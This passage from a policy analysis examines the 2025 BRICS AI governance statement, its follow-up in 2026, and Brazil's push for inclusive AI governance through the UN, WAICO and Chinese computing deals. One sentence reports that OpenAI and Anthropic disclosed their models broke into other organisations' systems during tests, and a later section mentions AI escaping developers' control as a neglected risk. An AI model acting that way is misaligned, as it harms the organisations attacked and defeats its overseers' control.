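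The BRICS members came closest to a joint task in diplomacy, where they would "seek to adopt" a common position, coordinate in international forums and help to get the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI working. They also invited other developing countries to contribute and said they were open to revising the guidelines. They did not create a fund or a body, set a deadline or require progress reports from members.

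The summit's main text, BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), summarises the AI statement in one paragraph, with small changes. In the AI statement, the leaders hoped for a "more equitable future" and governance for all countries, "especially those of the Global South". The declaration replaces "more equitable" with "more prosperous" and "especially" with "including", and adds "in accordance with sovereign laws". Each change makes the text a little less about inequality, Brazil's theme. It is unconfirmed who asked for the changes.

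### Military AI and artificial general intelligence

The guidelines "strictly refer to the use of AI in the non-military domain", which excludes autonomous weapons, targeting and AI in military command. The leaders gave no reason. The most likely one is that a group including China, India and Russia would have found it very hard to agree on a text covering military AI, in the same summer that its leaders condemned military strikes on Iran, another member. The exclusion made it easier to agree on civilian AI, but a government can follow every guideline and still build any weapons it wants.

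The other unusual clause concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. The leaders did not define the term. They called for a "prudent approach" with ethical research and responsible deployment, "with a view to helping accelerate economic growth", above all in emerging economies. They warned that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" could worsen inequality and create new technological dependence.

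Brazil, China, India and Indonesia had all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's warning about loss of control, but they didn't repeat it in Rio, where they and the other BRICS members described AGI as a problem of ownership. On this view, AGI that many countries shared and used responsibly would be mostly good. Someone worried about loss of control would answer that sharing a system nobody can control doesn't make it safer and may make it harder to stop. Concentrated ownership is still a serious concern, because a few companies with AGI could have enormous power over everyone else even if the technology worked as they intended. But the two risks call for different policies, and the leaders didn't propose any for either.

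### Sovereignty or human rights?

Around the same time, the Freedom Online Coalition published its own declaration on AI. The coalition is a group of 42 governments that promotes rights on the internet, and shares no members with BRICS. Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Focus*, compared the two texts for Data Privacy Brasil. They found that the coalition put human rights first, while BRICS prioritized digital sovereignty and development. They thought the most notable difference was over participation. The coalition actively promoted a role for civil society, and named the Internet Governance Forum and the AI for Good meetings, both open to non-governmental groups, as suitable places for debate. Its declaration also cited risk assessments and the UN's principles on business and human rights.

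The comparison is fair, though the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. The BRICS leaders supported each country's right to regulate "while upholding fundamental rights". They promised to cooperate closely with civil society, companies and academics, and called for independent audits, which would let outsiders check a system. Rodrigues and colleagues also wrote that BRICS did not specify how the UN's work should proceed. The leaders did name the two UN processes they wanted to see running, but did not explain how these should operate.

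The AI statement does not contain the words "human rights". Its promise to civil society follows a reminder of governments' "fundamental and leading role" and includes no seat, consultation or right of reply. On disinformation, the leaders listed "incitement of social unrest" among the dangers of fake content and wanted regulations as well as media education. Rodrigues and colleagues saw a more active role for public institutions in the BRICS statement than in the coalition's text, which emphasised free expression. Governments could use such rules against election fakes in a democracy or against protesters under authoritarian rule. The guidelines would not help anyone object, because they defer to national law at almost every point.

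A more favourable reading takes account of how much the members differ. Brazil, China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were never going to agree on a detailed charter of rights, and CEBRI's account of the post-summit discussion notes that enlargement had deepened the group's internal differences. Agonnoude and colleagues call the result an "overlapping consensus", a term from the philosopher John Rawls. They use it to mean that governments agree on general principles because each can interpret them to suit its own interests. They argue that this lets unlike states coordinate in international forums without adopting the same laws.

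This explains well how BRICS agreed on a text, but it is a weaker defence of what the text can do, because principles that each member interprets for itself will rarely require any of them to change. Agonnoude and colleagues themselves recommend adding a digital platform for aligning standards, faster mutual recognition of certificates, and a joint language model programme for the Global South's languages. Any of these would have given members something in the Rio statement to check at a later summit.

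### What happened under India's chairmanship

The BRICS foreign ministers reaffirmed their commitment to implementing the statement when they met in New York on 26 September, with India in the chair as the next president (BRICS, 2025). They again called for AI governance under the UN with a meaningful role for developing countries, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025).

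In May 2026 the BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi but could not agree on a joint statement because of differences over the war involving Iran. India instead published a chair's statement, reproduced in *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (Backer, 2026). Members recorded reservations about paragraphs on Gaza and the Red Sea but none about AI. The AI paragraph contains a promise to implement the Rio statement, along with support for wider access, safety and energy efficiency. It adds nothing on the UN, copyright or AGI. The ministers also praised two national events, India's AI summit and China's annual AI conference in Shanghai, less than a year after their leaders had warned against duplicating governance efforts.

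The leaders met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026 and adopted their declaration by consensus after negotiations over differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates, as Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026) reported. AI was less prominent than in the Rio declaration, where the leaders had singled out their AI statement in the fourth paragraph. The opening paragraphs of the New Delhi text, reproduced in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), mention innovation and resilience but not AI.

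*BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (朱, 2026) reports that the leaders recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development, almost word for word what the foreign ministers had accepted in May. *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (MK, 2026) describes promises on access, safety, security and cooperation, particularly for the Global South, and on digital skills. These themes continue from Rio, with more emphasis on preparing the workforce. It is unconfirmed whether the leaders renewed the commitment to implement the 2025 statement or kept its clauses on copyright and AGI.

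MK complained that they had proposed no restraint on frontier development, just when the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The Rio statement had proposed none either, but the omission was harder to excuse by September 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic had by then disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

Other BRICS bodies were more pointed than the leaders. In INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026), the members' science academies wrote that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms", which is very close to Brazil's original complaint. On decent work, the trade unions of the Fórum Sindical BRICS (2026) were much more precise than the leaders. They wanted a rule barring AI systems from taking the final decision to hire, discipline or dismiss someone without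 effective human supervision, and allowing workers to contest such decisions.

China takes the BRICS chair in 2027. In New Delhi its president, Xi Jinping, had already proposed that the members cooperate on open-source AI.

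## What does Brazil mean by inclusive AI governance, and what has it done to bring it about?

Brazilian officials use "inclusive" for three demands: that developing countries have a say in international AI rules, that those countries have access to computing power, data and models, and that every state be free to write its own laws and build its own systems. By late 2026 a Brazilian scientist sat on the UN's AI panel, and Brazil had signed the founding agreement of a new Chinese-led organisation. The government was also turning to Chinese companies for computing power while promising to build its own AI.

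### What officials have asked for

At the Paris AI summit on 10 February 2025, the foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, called for an inclusive process of international governance that gave developing countries "adequate representation" and involved bodies such as the UN, according to the ministry's text, which O Mundo Diplomático republished. He argued that unchecked control of AI by a few actors could seriously harm democratic systems.

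President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva spoke more about access. At the BRICS summit in July 2025, he said AI must not become "a privilege for a handful of countries", as D'Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. He also warned against letting it become a tool of manipulation for millionaires, so he was criticising private owners as well as rich states.

By June 2026 Brazil's emphasis had shifted towards national autonomy. At the G7 summit in France, Lula linked AI to digital sovereignty and argued that countries need the means to choose their own technological paths, according to Inversor Latam's *Lula pide la gobernanza multilateral de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). Celso Amorim, his chief foreign-policy adviser, had made a similar case at a security conference in Rio the day before. *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race*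 (Patrick, 2026) reports that Amorim saw "two poles, the United States and China", and thought Latin America and Europe were not leading in anything. He wanted Brazil to side with neither power and draw capital and technology from both, using its ties with BRICS and the Global South to balance between them.

These demands conflict in practice. A binding international rule limits what a country may do at home. Buying computing power from a foreign company is faster than building a national industry, but the buyer then depends on that company for parts and upgrades.

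Officials have also been unclear about who should have a say. León (2026), in *Brasil deve aproveitar aliança com China para soberania digital em IA*, reports that Lula wants AI governance to be intergovernmental, with a seat for every state. Ambassador Norberto Moretti, who spoke for Brazil when the UN launched its Global Dialogue in September 2025, asked for broad participation by all the sectors of society concerned, according to the Brazilian government's published text. Lula's version could exclude the researchers, companies and civil society groups that Moretti's allows for.

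### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

The two UN processes come closest to what Vieira asked for in Paris. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the scientific panel, according to the UN. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026. IISD, a sustainable-development research institute, reports that their term runs until 11 February 2029.

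The Panel writes annual reports and shorter briefs on AI's risks, opportunities and impacts, and presents its findings to the Global Dialogue, where governments and other groups discuss policy. The UN describes this as a way to give all member states the same information. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can make rules that bind governments.

The UN's *Panel Members* lists one Brazilian among the 40, Teresa Ludermir, a professor at the Federal University of Pernambuco who works on machine learning, neural networks and responsible AI. The only other Latin American members are from Chile and Mexico. Ludermir's appointment gives Brazil's scientists a voice on the panel, but like all the members she serves in a personal capacity and doesn't represent her government.

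The panel's members come from many countries, but they tend to work where resources are already concentrated. Those from Egypt, Iran, Nigeria, Saint Kitts and Nevis and Senegal hold posts at universities in Switzerland, Canada or the United States. Others work for Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind or Salesforce. This does not make them less able to judge the evidence, and a scientist who has left Dakar may know its problems very well. But a panel can include many countries without changing where people do AI research. Ludermir is a partial exception, since she works in the north-east of Brazil, far from the country's richest universities.

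No public record has turned up of what Brazil argued while governments were negotiating the two processes. The best evidence is Moretti's speech at the launch, after the negotiations had ended. He endorsed the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, and thanked its leaders for making sure the Global South was heard. Brazil may therefore have worked mainly through the group, which would make its own position hard to trace.

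Moretti said Brazil next wanted governments to consider "innovative voluntary financing options" for building capacity, and rules that would avoid "new forms of structural dependency". Because the financing would be voluntary, rich countries could pay nothing, much as the G20's wording on technology transfer had let companies share nothing. Moretti also invited every UN member to endorse the BRICS statement on AI.

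The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs recorded calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, and for developing countries to shape and govern AI as well as use it. Brazil had been making all these points since 2024, as had many others.

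Brazil's remarks in Geneva are unconfirmed. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China (2026), which includes Brazil, but the group's statement does not show Brazil's own priorities. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Nine days after the Geneva session closed, Brazil signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. The other founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela, and ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Esther Dweck, the minister for management and innovation in public services, represented Brazil at the ceremony.

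The Brazilian government gave mostly practical reasons for helping to found WAICO. By its account, reported in TeleSíntese's *Brasil participa da fundação de organização internacional WAICO voltada à cooperação* (2026), the organisation would match members that need AI with members that can supply it, support training, help to coordinate national strategies, and encourage joint research, including open-source projects. The organisation also aims to narrow inequalities in access and to help countries deal with AI's risks together. *Brasil adere iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (Farinelli, 2026) reports that Itamaraty stressed uses of AI that are beneficial, safe, ethical and centred on people.

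WAICO therefore meets two of Brazil's demands. It gives members a channel for obtaining technology and lets founders influence its procedures before they are fixed. China will probably have the most influence, because it is the host and has by far the most AI to supply of any member.

Unlike the Bletchley, G20 and BRICS texts, the founding agreement is a treaty. Brazil's signature did not complete its membership, and the government said joining would follow domestic procedures, including possible ratification. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China had become the first country to ratify the agreement, so Brazil had not yet ratified it.

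### Money and computers

Brazil began cooperating directly with China on AI before WAICO. During Lula's state visit to Beijing in May 2025, the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI, one of about twenty agreements from the trip. The signatories were Brazil's industry ministry and China's main economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, according to the bibliography of *Cooperação no campo da inteligência artificial* (Beiriz and Siqueira, 2025). Brazil's science ministry, MCTI, did not sign, although Beiriz and Siqueira write that Brazil's aims in the memorandum followed the Brazilian AI Plan.

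The memorandum covers at least five areas, including infrastructure, training and sharing experience with applications, according to Brasil de Fato's *China-Brazil AI agreement reinforces joint researches and infrastructure development* (2025). Beiriz and Siqueira mention a joint AI laboratory as one way to carry out the memorandum, but the laboratory's existence is unconfirmed.

In April 2026, MCTI signed a cooperation agreement with Serpro, the federal IT company, and the Chinese company iFlytek to develop AI for the Brazilian state. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China Strengthen AI Co-operation to Support State Capacity* (2026) reports the minister's assurance that the partners would develop technology jointly and transfer knowledge to Brazil. Because a named company has agreed to work with a named public body, this is a more concrete form of technology transfer than anything Brazil obtained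 in the G20, although its value depends on what iFlytek actually transfers.

In August, Lula announced a larger project, in which Huawei and iFlytek would help to expand Brazil's supercomputing capacity and develop language models in Portuguese. The National Education and Research Network (RNP), which connects Brazilian universities, will carry out the project, and the machines will be in the state of Rio de Janeiro. The estimated cost is R$1.276 billion over five years, and operations should begin in July 2027, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026). The government presented the project as a way to increase national control over data and digital services.

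The AI Plan provides for R$23 billion of investment up to 2028. The Huawei and iFlytek project would equal about 5.5% of that, though it is unclear whether its funding is part of the R$23 billion. That month the government also presented further measures to increase Brazil's capacity to develop and use AI, under the theme of technological sovereignty (Brasil de Fato, *Governo Lula lança plano brasileiro para inteligência artificial*, 2026). No reliable figure was found for the new phase or for how much of the R$23 billion the government had spent by then.

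With these projects, Brazil has put public money behind its demand for access, but nearly all the planned computing power was still unavailable at the end of 2026. Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a sociologist at the Federal University of ABC, told León that, because of the shortage, a researcher with a R$10 million grant for AI projects would spend R$5 million of it on cloud storage from a company such as Amazon or Huawei.

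### National rules and a national AI

Brazil can write its own AI law without the agreement of any foreign government. It is unconfirmed whether the Chamber of Deputies has voted on the Senate's AI bill, PL 2338/2023. If it has not, the delay is a matter of domestic politics.

Lawmakers have used this freedom elsewhere. At the G7, Lula presented Brazil's digital statute for children and adolescents, which places duties on companies whose online services reach young users, and new rules on the liability of platforms and AI companies for preventing online crime. "Regulating the digital environment is central to protecting fundamental rights," he said (in translation), according to Agência Gov's *No G7, Lula volta a defender regulação do ambiente digital* (2026). He cited a UNICEF finding that one in five Brazilians aged 12 to 17 had suffered sexual exploitation or abuse online. National rules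 let Brazil address such harms without waiting for a UN agreement, which could take a long time.

Lula went further on 25 October 2026, after winning re-election with 51.79% of the vote. He told supporters that he did not want to depend on Chinese or American AI and wanted to create Brazilian AI, according to RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency. He promised more teaching of mathematics and engineering, and data centres that would use Brazil's renewable energy. No Brazilian official text or second major outlet has been found that confirms the quotation, though it fits what his government had said all year.

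The victory speech included no budget or description of the system. "A Brazilian AI" could mean a model that Brazilians train from scratch on computers they control, or a foreign open model that they adapt to Portuguese. Adapting a foreign model is much cheaper and would work well for many public services, but Brazil would depend on developers abroad to release better models.

In November Brazil joined a pledge on the sustainable development of AI at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. Brasil de Fato's *Brasil assina na COP31 pacto global por IA sustentável e empregos* (2026) describes it as a global pact on sustainable AI and jobs. That report is the only evidence so far that Brazil signed, and the specific commitments are unconfirmed. The commitments could matter for Lula's data centres, which would need a lot of electricity even if all of it were renewable.

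### UN leadership and smaller clubs

Brazil can be criticised for asking for UN leadership while doing much of its AI diplomacy in smaller groups. WAICO is the hardest of these to reconcile with that request. As chair of BRICS in 2025, Brazil secured a warning against duplicating governance efforts, but a year later it helped to found WAICO, which Caixin Global (2026) describes as operating outside the UN system. WAICO's tasks include training and cooperation on access, which are also among the main subjects of the UN Dialogue.

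In Brazil's defence, *Governança da IA e Sul Global* (Spellmann, 2026) reasonably argues that some 190 countries can hardly act at once, so a few have to begin. WAICO's tasks include working with UN bodies, and its founding agreement upholds the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the State Council of China. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. By inviting endorsements of the BRICS statement, Moretti likewise tried to take a small group's text to the whole UN.

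This answer works better for a statement than for an organisation. Governments can bring a BRICS text to the UN with almost no extra money or staff, but a permanent body needs its own staff, money and projects, and poorer members have few officials to send to both that body and the UN. Spellmann also cites a UN assessment that 118 of the UN's 193 members had taken part in no major international initiative on AI governance. WAICO has 29 founders, some of which, including Brazil, already belonged to other initiatives, so it can have brought in only a minority of the 118. Delegations from 163 countries went to the UN Dialogue in Geneva. The UN has done far more than WAICO to give a say to the countries that Brazil claims to be speaking up for.

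### Exchanging one dependence for another

A supercomputer from Huawei would still leave Brazil dependent on foreign suppliers. Silveira favours a closer alliance with China, but he told León that Brazil could not absorb Chinese knowledge without its own infrastructure and control over its own data. The government replies that it will not depend on any single model, Chinese or Western, and that it talks to everyone who can help. Ettore Arpini, founder of the AI training organisation Plures, sees Brazil's ability to move between China and the West as an advantage.

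Having two possible suppliers improves a buyer's bargaining position before it signs a contract. It helps much less afterwards, because a machine built around one company's chips and software is expensive to move to another's. For the RNP project, it therefore matters whether Brazilian engineers can maintain and upgrade the system themselves and whether their models will run on other hardware. The announcement did not settle either question. Political pressure could also narrow the choice of suppliers. Patrick, writing about Amorim's speech, noted that Washington was restricting exports of advanced chips and that the rivalry was already putting pressure on Brazil.

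Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, attacks the aim itself. According to León's report of his article, he argued that countries that each build their own computers, datasets and models would end up with "synchronised mediocrity", rebuilding last year's technology while American companies invented the next. He thinks they would do better to use what those companies have already built. His government has an obvious interest in that conclusion, since it is trying to organise allies around its own supply chains through a project called Pax Silica. But the point about cost is serious, because R$1.276 billion over five years is unlikely to produce a rival to the best American or Chinese models.

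A country may reasonably pay more for a weaker domestic system if it handles tax records or court files and must keep working during a trade dispute. The same choice would make little sense for a chatbot that helps with homework. Brazil's case for sovereignty is strongest when it is limited to particular public uses, but Lula promised the country its own AI without any such limit.

### The risks of the most capable models

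Because Brazil has focused on access and sovereignty, it has given little attention to frontier risk, the subject of the declaration it signed up to at Bletchley. At the G7, Lula named autonomous weapons, hate speech, disinformation, child abuse, violence against women and worsening conditions at work. Moretti's UN speech focused on development and dependency. Neither the quoted passage from Lula nor Moretti's text covers AI systems escaping their developers' control or helping someone make a biological weapon.

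The harms Lula named are already happening to Brazilians, whereas Brazil has no frontier developer to regulate. Access to computers and specialists can also serve safety, because a government that has both can test a foreign company's model itself instead of taking the company's word about how dangerous it is. The UN Panel, which Brazil supported, covers risks as well as benefits, and its co-chair Yoshua Bengio led the International AI Safety Report.

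These arguments justify Brazil's priorities better than they justify its silence. Extra computing power helps with safety only if someone uses it for testing, and the uses announced for the RNP project are language models and data processing. Countries without frontier developers are still exposed to models released elsewhere, because a cyberattack by a capable model can reach a Brazilian hospital as easily as an American one.

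Open-source development, which Brazil has backed in BRICS and WAICO, sharpens the conflict. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), both researchers in Recife and criminals can run and adapt it without permission, and the company cannot take it back. The benefits probably outweigh that danger for the modest Portuguese-language models Brazil is planning, but they may not for the most powerful models that foreign companies could release. Brazil has not publicly explained which models it would consider too dangerous to release openly.
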